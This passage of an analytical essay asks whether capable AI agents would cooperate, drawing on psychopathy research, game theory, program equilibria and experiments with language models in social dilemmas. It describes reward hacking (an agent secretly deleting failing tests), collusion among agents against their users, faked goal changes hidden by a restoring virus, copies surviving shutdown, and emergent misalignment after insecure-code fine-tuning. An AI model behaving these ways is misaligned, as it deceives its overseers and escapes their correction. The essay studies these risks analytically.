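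Machiavellianism is a better test of callousness without impulsiveness. O'Boyle and colleagues found that its correlation with job performance was only −0.07, and the results varied enough that in some kinds of work there may be no loss of performance. Its correlation with harmful behaviour at work was stronger, at 0.25, so about 58% of people with above-average Machiavellianism would also be above average in such behaviour. In the hedge fund study, Machiavellianism had no effect on returns.

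O'Boyle and colleagues also report that Machiavellians have relatively successful careers, especially in loosely organised workplaces, and that their advantage tends to shrink as organisations become more structured. The bargaining view would predict this, since clear rules and regular checks make manipulation easier to detect. To explain the small loss in performance, they argue that most jobs require reliable alliances, and that colleagues who catch someone betraying their trust start to protect themselves.

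But these studies measure people's willingness to manipulate better than their skill at it. Machiavellians think they are skilful manipulators, yet their emotional intelligence is lower than they suppose. Unskilled manipulators get caught and suffer the consequences. So the average includes many people who would like to exploit others but aren't good at it, and it may obscure a smaller group who are.

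Whom a callous person cooperates with also matters. O'Boyle and colleagues give the example of a criminal organisation, where an aggressive and emotionless member may be considered a good colleague as long as he directs these qualities at outsiders. His colleagues would have no reason to punish him, and his career might go very well.

### Exploiters do well while they are rare

*Frequency dependence* may explain why most people don't exploit others, even if doing so can benefit them. It means that how well a strategy works depends on how many others are using it. The psychologist Linda Mealey applied this idea to psychopathy in 1995. A cheat does well among trusting people, but as cheats become more common, people grow suspicious and cheating stops working.

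A small model with illustrative numbers shows how this works. Suppose a share *x* of the people in a market are exploiters, who always cheat, and everyone else is honest. People meet at random. Two honest people get 3 points each, and two exploiters get 1 each. An exploiter gets 5 from an honest person who doesn't check the goods, who then gets 0. If the honest person does check, she walks away with 1 point and the exploiter gets nothing. Honest people check more when cheating is common, so let the chance of a check be 5*x*. The average payoffs are then:

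*Exploiter: 5(1 − x)(1 − 5x) + x*

*Honest: 3(1 − x) + 5x²*

| Share of exploiters | Chance of a check | Exploiter's payoff | Honest person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4.71 | 2.97 |
| 5% | 25% | 3.61 | 2.86 |
| 10% | 50% | 2.35 | 2.75 |
| 15% | 75% | 1.21 | 2.66 |

The two payoffs are equal when about 8% of people are exploiters. Below that share, exploiters score higher than honest people and tend to spread. Above it, they score lower and tend to decline, so the population in this model should settle near 8% exploiters. Everyone then gets about 2.79 points, which is less than the 3 they would get if nobody cheated.

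This counts against one version of the claim that capable agents tend to be cooperative, in which uncooperative agents arise but lose out. In the model, they lose out only while their share is above the balance point. If exploiters learned to pass half of the checks, that point would rise from about 8% to about 17%. Honest people could lower it again by checking more carefully, so the outcome depends on which side improves faster.

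Whether human psychopathy evolved this way is uncertain. *Is it good to be bad?*, by Ene, Wong and Salali, reviews the idea that psychopathy is an adaptive strategy based on deception and manipulation, but notes that most researchers regard it as a mental disorder. Psychopathy is rare, which fits both views, because disorders are usually rare too. The model also assumes that exploiters can find new victims, but in a village where everyone soon hears about a theft, even the first exploiter might do badly.

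### An agent that is patient but indifferent

Diagnosed psychopaths are poor examples of an agent with foresight and self-control but no concern for others, because the diagnosis requires several problems that such an agent would not have. The closest human examples are probably Machiavellians and people who are very callous but not very impulsive. On average, they seem to do only slightly worse at work than other people, or no worse, and they do more harm.

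There is some evidence that an agent like this would still cooperate a good deal. The players Gervais and colleagues studied defected in low-value relationships, which is compatible with treating valuable partners well. Someone who planned to stay in a profession for forty years would have even more reason to treat them well. But he would be cooperating strategically, so people he didn't need or never expected to see again couldn't rely on his cooperation.

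The most capable psychopaths may be missing from the research. Questionnaires ask people to report their own callousness, and a careful manipulator has no reason to answer honestly. Ratings by colleagues miss anyone whose colleagues haven't noticed their callousness. There is no good evidence that capable psychopaths who go undetected are common, but a finding that callous people usually get caught is less reassuring if researchers have mostly studied the ones who were caught.

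Moreover, the small penalties for callousness in these studies were measured in people, who need others and can be punished by them. An agent without those constraints might face no penalty.

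## Which conditions of human cooperation artificial agents share

A finding about humans applies to AI systems only to the extent that they share the mechanism that produced it. For example, callous people lose jobs and friends partly because others find them out and stop dealing with them. This finding has very little bearing on an AI agent unless others can detect its callousness and avoid it. An agent without this mechanism won't necessarily be uncooperative, because it might cooperate for a reason that no human has.

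Railton thinks that many elements of his argument don't depend on details specific to humans, because default trust brings benefits through "very generic dynamics of agents and groups of agents". He is right about the incentives, since any patient agent, human or artificial, has the same reason to cooperate if it keeps meeting a partner who can retaliate. But whether AI agents are in that position is a factual question, and the answer varies across the conditions that make people cooperate.

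### The human mechanisms

| Mechanism in humans | Present AI agents |
|---|---|
| A long helpless childhood | Lack it |
| Dependence on others' skills | Have it in part, since they need people for hardware and power |
| Reputation | Have a substitute in the reputation of the model and its developer |
| Punishment that hurts | Have a substitute in retraining and withdrawal |
| Similar strength | Lack it |
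| Inherited social emotions | Lack them, but may learn something similar from text |
| A single body that nobody can copy | Lack it |

An infant has to get along with the particular people who feed and protect her for years, whereas a language model receives its training data whether or not anybody likes the model. Railton suggests that machines could have something like a childhood, in which they watch countless hours of human behaviour, learn to predict it, and then work as apprentices alongside people. Self-driving cars, for example, could learn how forceful and how deferential to be when merging into rush-hour traffic on a bridge. This would teach a machine a great deal about people, but the machine still wouldn't need to get along with them unless its designers arranged a dependence similar to the infant's.

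Human adults depend on more people than infants do, but AI systems seem to depend on fewer others as they become more capable. A single language model can help with law, medicine and programming, while most people would need a different colleague for each. AI systems still need people to make chips, supply electricity and let them run, but an agent that handles a company's accounts gets its electricity however it treats the staff. Its misconduct matters mainly to its developer, who may lose customers and decide to retrain or withdraw the model.

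A trader who fears a fine stays honest even though she would still like to cheat. Retraining changes the agent itself, so it can work even on an agent that fears nothing. It might remove the wish to cheat, which would make it better than a fine, but it might instead teach the agent which kinds of cheating its developers notice. The agent would behave the same way in either case while someone is checking. Threats are less reliable with artificial agents than with people. Prison deters most people because they want to be free, but an agent that only wants to finish today's task loses nothing if someone deletes it afterward.

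People can currently switch AI systems off, but the systems have no comparable power over people. When present systems behave well, they therefore do so as the weaker party, and the limits implied by the bargaining arguments apply.

Emotions such as guilt matter most when nobody is watching. The trader gains 2 points by cheating an honest stranger, so if guilt would lower her payoff by more than 2 points, she stays honest even when she is certain to get away with cheating. Railton thinks agents could keep norms without such feelings. Self-regulation and the ability to make commitments would enable an agent to keep a norm, but guilt also gives it a reason to. An agent without guilt would need a substitute, such as a fixed rule or a weight on other people's interests.

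### What copying changes

Cooperation is common throughout nature, according to Bryson (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pro-Social Behaviour*. By cooperation she means acts that cost the actor something, at least at the time, and benefit another. It evolves easily because those who benefit very probably carry copies of the same genes for helping. Biologists often express this as *Hamilton's rule*, by which a gene for helping tends to spread if

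*r × b > c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is how closely the two are related, from 0 to 1. If the helper loses 2 points, a full sibling (*r* = 0.5) must gain more than 4 for the gene to spread, while an identical twin (*r* = 1) must gain more than 2.

Copies of an AI agent can cooperate without reputation or punishment, as identical twins can, if they share a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. The goal is served equally well whichever copy makes the paperclips. Some agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, even ended their own runs to get information for others, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) mention in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

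Copies that each want something for themselves, such as two copies of a trader who cares only about her own points, have the usual reasons to cheat each other. Some theorists argue that each copy should cooperate anyway because the other is bound to reach the same decision, but this argument is controversial.

Copying also removes a reason to cooperate with others, because an agent with enough computers can copy itself instead of trading with someone like Joe in Hall's example.

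Reputation and punishment both require knowing whom one is dealing with. Suppose the trader could escape the consequences of being found out, with probability *n*, by reappearing under a new name. Only a fraction 1 − *n* of discoveries would then cost her anything, so the condition for honesty in the repeated game becomes

*δ ≥ 1/(1 + q(1 − n))*

If her customers always notice short weight (*q* = 1) but she escapes 90% of the time, she needs a discount factor of about 0.91 to stay honest, instead of 0.5. Punishing a copy may also achieve little, because shutting down one of a thousand copies hardly matters to an agent if the others carry on with the same goal. Everitt, Lea and Hutter warn in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that copies on other machines may keep running after someone shuts down the original.

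On the other hand, copies of a model tend to behave alike, so people can pool what they learn from different copies. Suppose victims notice a certain kind of cheating one time in 1,000. A person who cheats this way ten times has a 99% chance of going unnoticed. If a model does it 10,000 times across all its conversations, somebody will almost certainly notice, and the developer can correct every copy at once. So reputation could work better on AI models than on people, if people can tell which model they dealt with and the developer has a reason to act.

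### Agents that read each other's code

Some features of AI agents could make them more cooperative than people. The best-studied one is that a program can read another program. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers a single prisoner's dilemma in which each player gives a computer a program to play on his or her behalf, and each program can read the other. He proposes a program that works like this:

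*If the other player's program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If the trader and the stranger both submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3 points. If the trader submits anything else, the texts don't match, so the stranger's program defects and the trader gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching to another program, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. The players cooperate without repeating the game or caring about each other. In the ordinary game, the trader could cheat without changing the stranger's move, but here any change to her program makes his program defect.

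This result assumes that a shared computer runs exactly the programs the players submitted. If the trader could show one program and run another, she would face the ordinary dilemma again.

Cooperation of this kind can also be unfair. Tennenholtz proves a result close to the folk theorem, but for games played only once. In a program equilibrium, a customer could therefore always pay in good coin while the trader gives short weight half the time.

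A simple program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the two copies defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues say that a population of such programs would resemble a war between incompatible cliques.

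Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which bases its choice on what the other program will do rather than on that program's exact text. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

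What two FairBots do is less obvious. Each needs a proof about the other, whose behaviour depends on finding a proof about the first, so it seems that they could just as well both defect. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It applies to formal systems that can describe their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if statement P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

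1. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes P true.
2. The proof system can establish step 1 from the code of the two programs, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. Each FairBot therefore finds its proof, and they cooperate.

This works even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different programming languages, but it assumes that each has unlimited time to search for a proof. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains that two copies that check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. How high it needs to be is an open problem.

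Programs that seem friendly can behave surprisingly badly. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. If it checks only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection is longer than that. If it can check much longer proofs, two copies of it defect against each other, by the same reasoning that makes two FairBots cooperate.

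It is also doubtful that any of this would help people much. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. They prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperators do. People can have programs act for them, but they can't submit their own minds for inspection or check long proofs in the middle of a negotiation. Levine warns that AI agents that can read each other might collude against the people they work for, in ways that people could neither match nor detect. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma as a model of collusion, and they found that programs could sustain more of it when the programs knew more about each other.

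Present AI agents mostly can't read each other like this. Levine says that even the engineers who design current systems often can't understand what these systems are thinking except by reading the text the systems write while reasoning. One substitute is for AI agents to write short programs that act for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time, even with the programs' names hidden.

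That is far from proof, but it might be enough. If every agent judges others correctly 88% of the time, two constrained maximisers recognise each other about 77% of the time, and each mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one 12% of the time. By Gauthier's calculation, constraint then serves an agent better than straightforward maximisation once about 10% of the population practises it. Programs written to mislead their readers would presumably cause more mistakes. A program also commits an agent only while it runs, and the agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games could rewrite their programs between matches.

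### Agents that change their own goals

An agent might also become a better partner by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that such a change can serve the agent's original goals. This conflicts with the usual claim that an agent would preserve its goals. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar exception, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts and can then make deals more easily.

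Suppose an agent that wants only paperclips can make 50 alone and 100 with help from Alice. It promises her a reward that would reduce its total by 20. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would only leave it with fewer paperclips, so it would break the promise. Alice foresees this and doesn't help. If the agent first changes its goals so that it would hate breaking a promise, and Alice can see this, she helps and it ends up with 80 paperclips instead of 50. So an agent that wants only paperclips has reason to start caring about keeping its promises too.

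Miller and colleagues think an agent will usually change its goals only if it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. An agent much stronger than everyone else therefore has no reason to change. One that faces a few others strong enough to matter will probably change somewhat. An agent among many equals who compete fiercely to survive may have to replace nearly all its original goals with ones that help it influence others.

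They think this violates only a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in any environment. It is compatible with the weaker version, which says that each combination is possible in some environment.

If the change in the agent's values is genuine, it could last after the agent no longer needs anyone. In the story that opens the paper, a paperclip-maker gives weight to human welfare while its programmers can still switch it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to do so. A lasting change like this would solve the main problem with strategic cooperation, which is that it can end when the balance of power shifts. But the change has to happen while the agent is still weak enough to need others.

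The agent would do even better by only pretending to change its goals. Miller and colleagues mention that it could hide a virus near its code that would later restore the old ones. Others therefore need evidence that is hard to fake. There is little such evidence for present AI systems, since nobody can reliably read their goals.

The ability to change goals could also make an agent's reputation less useful. Someone who cheats usually loses future partners, but an agent that cheats and then visibly makes itself honest loses fewer, so its good record is weaker evidence that it won't cheat next time. An agent could also benefit from changing its goals in ways that don't make it nicer. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents would get nothing.

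### Training for task success

Evolution shaped human goals, but, as Bryson notes, the makers of AI systems decide what goals those systems have. If developers reward only task success, training rewards any method that succeeds. Suppose a programming agent gets 1 point if its code passes every test and 0 otherwise. If repairing the code earns the point on 40% of attempts and secretly deleting the failed test earns it on 95%, training tends to make deletion more common.

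People are also paid for results, but they usually already have a conscience and a reputation to protect. Developers can reward agents for honesty and consideration as well as success, and often have commercial reasons to do so. If an agent became cooperative because of those rewards, its cooperation would be evidence about its developers' choices more than about the effects of capability.

### Norms learned from human text

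Language models may also adopt human norms because they learned from people. Railton wrote in 2020 that AI systems had begun to learn grammar and meaning from large bodies of language without being programmed with the rules. He wondered whether they could learn what matters ethically in human life in a similar way.

During *pre-training*, a model learns to predict text, and it does this better if it represents why characters feel betrayed after someone breaks a promise. But the text also contains the speeches of swindlers and tyrants, and the model learns to continue those too. A pre-trained model can therefore produce many kinds of character, and later training makes some of them more likely to appear.

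The mix of text a model is trained on seems to affect its behaviour a good deal. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models on different mixes. Extra documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models give more misaligned answers in tests. Extra documents about AI systems that behave well reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Because the models were the same size, the difference in their answers probably came from their training text rather than their capability.

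Later training can also undo good behaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the training didn't have this effect. The model seems to have learned what kind of assistant to be, as well as how to write insecure code.

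The cooperativeness a model inherits from text can be real and useful, but it isn't a result of capability, just as a clever child with French-speaking parents doesn't speak French because she is clever. Inherited norms may also come with human faults, such as favouring one's own group, and it is unclear which group a language model would treat as its own. This inheritance would probably matter less in a system that gained most of its abilities from later training on tasks.

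### Corporations and states

Railton compares AI systems with organisations such as governments and companies, which can keep contracts without feelings of their own. An organisation's goals may overlap only partly with those of its members. Organisations can also be opaque, since asking how one came to do something may not reveal any definite decision process.

Organisations are a useful comparison for artificial agents. Organisations have no bodies to imprison, yet courts can fine them, restrict what they do or dissolve them. Critch and colleagues note that one company can read another's bylaws, much as one program can read another's code. Companies also pose a similar identity problem, because a dishonest one can close and reopen under a new name. Governments respond by keeping public registers and sometimes holding directors personally responsible, and they could require something similar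 for AI agents.

The comparison between organisations and AI agents fails because organisations consist of people. Levine thinks this keeps large institutions roughly in line with human interests for now. A company needs an accountant to falsify its accounts, and she may refuse, tell a journalist or worry about going to prison. She had a childhood, she can feel ashamed, and she has one body and one name, so the mechanisms that make people cooperate still operate inside the company, even though the company itself has none of them. If an AI agent does the accounts alone, there is no accountant who might refuse.

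For the same reason, the good behaviour of organisations today may be a poor guide to how they will behave in future. Levine expects competition to push them to hand more decisions to technology they don't understand, because those that hold back will lose. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI agents would lose many of these internal checks, even if its bylaws, its contracts and the laws that apply to it stayed the same.

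## How AI systems behave when cooperation is tested

The arguments about artificial agents so far concern what they would have reason to do. Researchers can also test what AI systems actually do when cheating would benefit them. The simplest of these systems learn a game from its rewards alone, so their behaviour can't come from human text or from a developer's efforts to teach good conduct.

### Why agents that learn alone tend to defect

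Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and both start by choosing at random. Each one estimates how many points each move earns and gradually plays the higher-scoring move more often. While its partner is choosing at random, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 points and defecting earns 3. Defecting still earns more as the partner's habits change, so both programs learn to defect. After that, a program that cooperates alone gets 0 points instead of 1, so it soon returns to defecting.

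Retaliation could make cooperation the better strategy, but neither program learns this because neither retaliates consistently while it is still choosing at random. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, add that a standard learning program treats its partner as a fixed part of its surroundings, although the partner is also learning. The paper on solipsistic superintelligence makes the same criticism of AI research in general.

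Getting better at earning rewards therefore doesn't by itself make agents cooperate. But these learners are too simple to be strong evidence about highly capable agents, which might notice that their partners respond to them. Most of the experiments that do produce cooperation give agents some way to account for how their partners respond.

### Letting agents choose their partners

An agent that cheats earns very little if all the others avoid it. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tested whether this risk would make learning agents behave better. They ran a population of 16 agents for 30,000 rounds. In each round, every agent saw the last move of every possible partner, picked a partner, and played a single prisoner's dilemma with it.

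The agents learned from different rewards. Selfish agents learned from their own points and utilitarian agents from both players' points. Norm-keeping agents received a penalty for defecting against an agent that had cooperated last time, kind agents received a reward whenever they cooperated, and equality-seeking agents received a reward when the two payoffs were similar. Four more types had the opposite, antisocial rewards. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the others.

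Where utilitarian or kind agents were the majority, about 70% of players were cooperating by the end. Where norm-keepers were the majority, about 60% were, even though the norm-keepers cooperated nearly all the time. The norm-keepers often picked aggressive partners, who exploited them. A norm-keeper's reward depended only on whether it had broken the rule itself, so it had no reason to avoid such partners.

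Selfish agents mostly defected, even though others could see their last move and avoid them. Their cooperation rate fell to about 10% among utilitarians. The payoffs in this version of the game help explain this, because cooperating raises the two players' total from 4 points to 6 if the partner cooperates, and from 2 to 4 if the partner defects. A utilitarian agent therefore cooperates with everyone, so a selfish one loses nothing by exploiting it. Selfish agents kept cooperating longest among equality-seekers, at a rate of about 40%, roughly the same as the equality-seekers' own rate.

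Tennant and colleagues cite an earlier study in which partner choice led even a wholly selfish population to cooperate, so partner choice can produce cooperation, but not reliably. All the agents in their own experiment learned in the same way and had networks of the same size. The large differences in how often they cooperated came from what the researchers rewarded and which other agents they interacted with, as expected if capability does not determine an agent's goals.

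The same group's earlier paper, *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), separates two reasons to defect. A player may defect from greed, to gain by exploiting a cooperator, or from fear of being exploited while cooperating. The prisoner's dilemma involves both. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each may hunt a hare instead because he doubts that the other will turn up. Fear is the only reason to defect in this game, so an agent that was better at predicting its partner could overcome the problem without becoming any less selfish.

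### Judging what kind of agent the other one is

An agent that models other minds can do more than react to their last move. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, published in 2025, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. If Bob is such an agent and is dealing with Alice, he tries to maximise

*U(Bob) = R(Bob) + b × R(Alice)*

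Here the two *R*s are the players' payoffs and *b* is how confident Bob is that Alice is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. The formula resembles Railton's recipe, except that the weight on Alice's interests depends on evidence about her.

Suppose Bob can pay 1 point to give Alice 3. He does it if 3*b* is greater than 1, so he needs to be more than a third confident. He starts at 50%, with the remaining probability split between Alice being selfish and Alice being an altruist who values everyone equally, so he gives. If Alice then keeps her points when it is her turn, his confidence falls to about 2% and he stops giving. If she gives, it rises to about 66%. He can't be much surer than that because an altruist would have given as well. (These figures assume that each player makes a mistake in 2.5% of turns, the error rate in the main simulations.)

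The researchers then let small populations evolve, with successful types gradually replacing others. When each pair met only once or twice, selfish agents won. When pairs met three or more times, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type. They also succeeded in single meetings if enough other agents were watching, but lost to selfish agents when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of what they saw. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they beat tit for tat and other well-known strategies under nearly all the conditions the researchers tried.

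This simulation is some of the best evidence for the version of the claim in which uncooperative agents arise but lose out. It also links cooperation to ability, because agents that can infer what others want sustain cooperation where simpler strategies fail. But the designers supplied the formula for conditional concern for others, so the simulation shows that this concern can spread once some agents have it, not that learning about other minds would produce it.

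Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only agents of its own type. Once Bob is sure that Alice is an altruist, *b* is close to zero and he has no reason to give her anything, however generous she is. An artificial agent built like this could be an excellent partner to others like it, but it would give humans' interests no weight if it correctly recognised that they were built differently.

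### Training against varied opponents

Weis and colleagues got purely selfish learning agents to cooperate. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds. Half of the games were against another learning agent, and half were against a simple program with randomly chosen tendencies, such as nearly always cooperating after mutual cooperation but rarely after a betrayal. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

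The learning agents came to cooperate with each other with two different learning methods. They ended up defecting if the researchers told them at the start whom they were playing, or if they had trained only against another learner. Cooperation seems to have required both a variety of opponents and having to work out who the opponent was.

The researchers traced the result through three steps:

1. Training against varied opponents teaches an agent to work out its current opponent's habits during a game and adapt to them.
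2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to shape its behaviour so that it kept cooperating on unfair terms.
3. When two extortioners train against each other, each one's pressure makes the other more cooperative, and both end up cooperating.

The result partly supports two of the three positions. As Railton would expect, the agents cooperated because they had learned to read one another. But they never came to care about each other, and pressure from an equally skilled opponent kept them cooperating, as the bargaining view would predict. The second step is less encouraging. One agent could keep learning while the other could adapt only in ways it had already learned, and the first extorted the second. People who deal with an AI system that learns much faster than they do could be in a similar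 position to the second agent.

The result also might not hold for more capable agents. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues say was long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable agent might learn to count the rounds, and cooperation could then break down from the last round backwards.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models have already absorbed human norms and a large literature on the prisoner's dilemma from their training text. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play many two-player games repeatedly. OpenAI's GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest. In the prisoner's dilemma it cooperated with a cooperative partner, but if its partner defected even once, it defected for the rest of the game. It did worse at games where players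 have to take turns getting what they want. Its play changed when the researchers gave it more information about the other player, or asked it to predict the other's move before choosing its own.

Newer models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested how this reasoning affects cooperation using the *public goods game*. Four players each decide whether to put their money into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four players. If everyone contributes, everyone's money doubles, but each player gets back only 50 cents of every dollar they put in themselves.

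When GPT-4o played a single round without explicit reasoning, it contributed in 96% of trials. When the researchers had it work through 15 steps first, it contributed in 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. They then compared ordinary and reasoning models from four companies, with 100 trials of each game:

| Company | Models, without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Share given away in dictator game |
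|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek | V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

Cooperation fell in every model family, but by very different amounts. Claude still cooperated nearly all the time when it reasoned, so careful reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model defect. The dictator game results were also less bleak than the others, since even the reasoning models gave away 28% to 42% of the money, roughly what people give.

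Reasoning also made some models less willing to enforce norms. In a game where models could pay to punish a player who had cheated someone else, GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59%. But DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its ordinary one in the same game.

Li and Shirado next put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In groups with two of each, about 58% of the players cooperated at first, but fewer than half did by the end because GPT-4o's cooperation fell more than o1's rose. Within mixed groups, though, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it.

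Whether uncooperative models would lose out therefore depends on how companies compare them. A company would prefer GPT-4o if it compared whole teams, but o1 if it compared individual agents within a mixed team. If it kept replacing the low earners in a mixed team, it would eventually have a team that earned very little. The experiment didn't replace any agents, so it shows these incentives but not their long-term effects.

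### Adding rewards and punishments

People often keep cooperation going in public goods games by punishing free riders. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the same opportunity. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, agents first chose between a group that allowed members to reward and punish each other and one that didn't. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to a fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared out. A punishment cost the punisher one token and the target three. Each agent would get 52 tokens a round if all cooperated fully, and 40 if nobody contributed.

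| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
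| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |

Free riders here are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. In the human experiment that this design builds on, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which all contributed less than the four ordinary models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that cooperation does not naturally follow from greater capability.

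The three rows for o3-mini, which show the same model with different amounts of reasoning, complicate this. Its contributions rose as it reasoned more, but its payoff fell, and at high effort it earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed. Punishment may be one reason, since each use destroys four tokens and it was more common relative to rewards at high effort than at low. Players were also more divided at high effort, with about two thirds of contributions at 15 tokens or more and nearly a third at 5 or fewer. Judged by contributions alone, o3-mini at high effort would look like the most cooperative of the reasoning models, although it benefited its group the least.

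### Whether cooperation changes with capability

In these two studies, the models that are better at hard problems mostly cooperated less. This is evidence against a simple upward trend in cooperation as capability grows, but it doesn't establish a downward one. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, contributed slightly more than the full model, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, and Claude hardly changed. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones have replaced them.

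It is also unclear how much these games reveal about a model's character. DeepSeek-V3 gave away nearly half of its money in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3% of prisoner's dilemmas. Ordinary selfishness doesn't explain this, since a selfish agent would have kept the money. A likely explanation is that the model recognised the prisoner's dilemma and gave the textbook rational answer, which is to defect, as a generous economics student might in an exam. Reasoning could make this more common, because it gives a model time to work out which game it is playing.

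Results also depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in 23% of trials in Li and Shirado's public goods game, but in the version with repeated rounds and sanctions it gave 14 tokens out of 20 and never counted as a free rider. The finding that 15 steps of reasoning made GPT-4o less cooperative is also hard to interpret. The researchers had the model break the decision into sub-problems, and in one example the last sub-problem was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A model that includes that step will tend to defect, but it might have cooperated if one of the steps had been to consider the group's needs.

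A prompt can also tell a model what kind of character to be. In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated a hunter-gatherer society in which language models played four moral types. Some agents helped everyone, some helped those who reciprocated, some helped only their relatives, and some were selfish. Over 20 runs, the agents that helped everyone or reciprocated survived most stably, and selfish agents did badly.

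This result seems to support the view that uncooperative agents lose out, but the experiment's rules partly guarantee it. Newborn agents have so little health that they usually need food from a parent, and the researchers define selfish agents as giving their offspring none. The experiment also can't show which type a capable model would tend to be, since the same model could play any type.

Finally, developers train their models to be helpful and considerate to differing degrees. Claude's steady cooperation may come from Anthropic's training and o1's defection from OpenAI's, and capability may have little to do with either. To separate the effects of training and capability, researchers would need models that differ in capability but have had the same training in how to behave. They would also need to test them in unfamiliar situations where the models don't realise their cooperativeness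 is being tested.

### Running a business

Longer tasks come closer to this. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model runs a vending-machine business. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and answers customers' complaints. Its score is the money it ends up with. In one version, several models run rival machines in the same place and can email one another.

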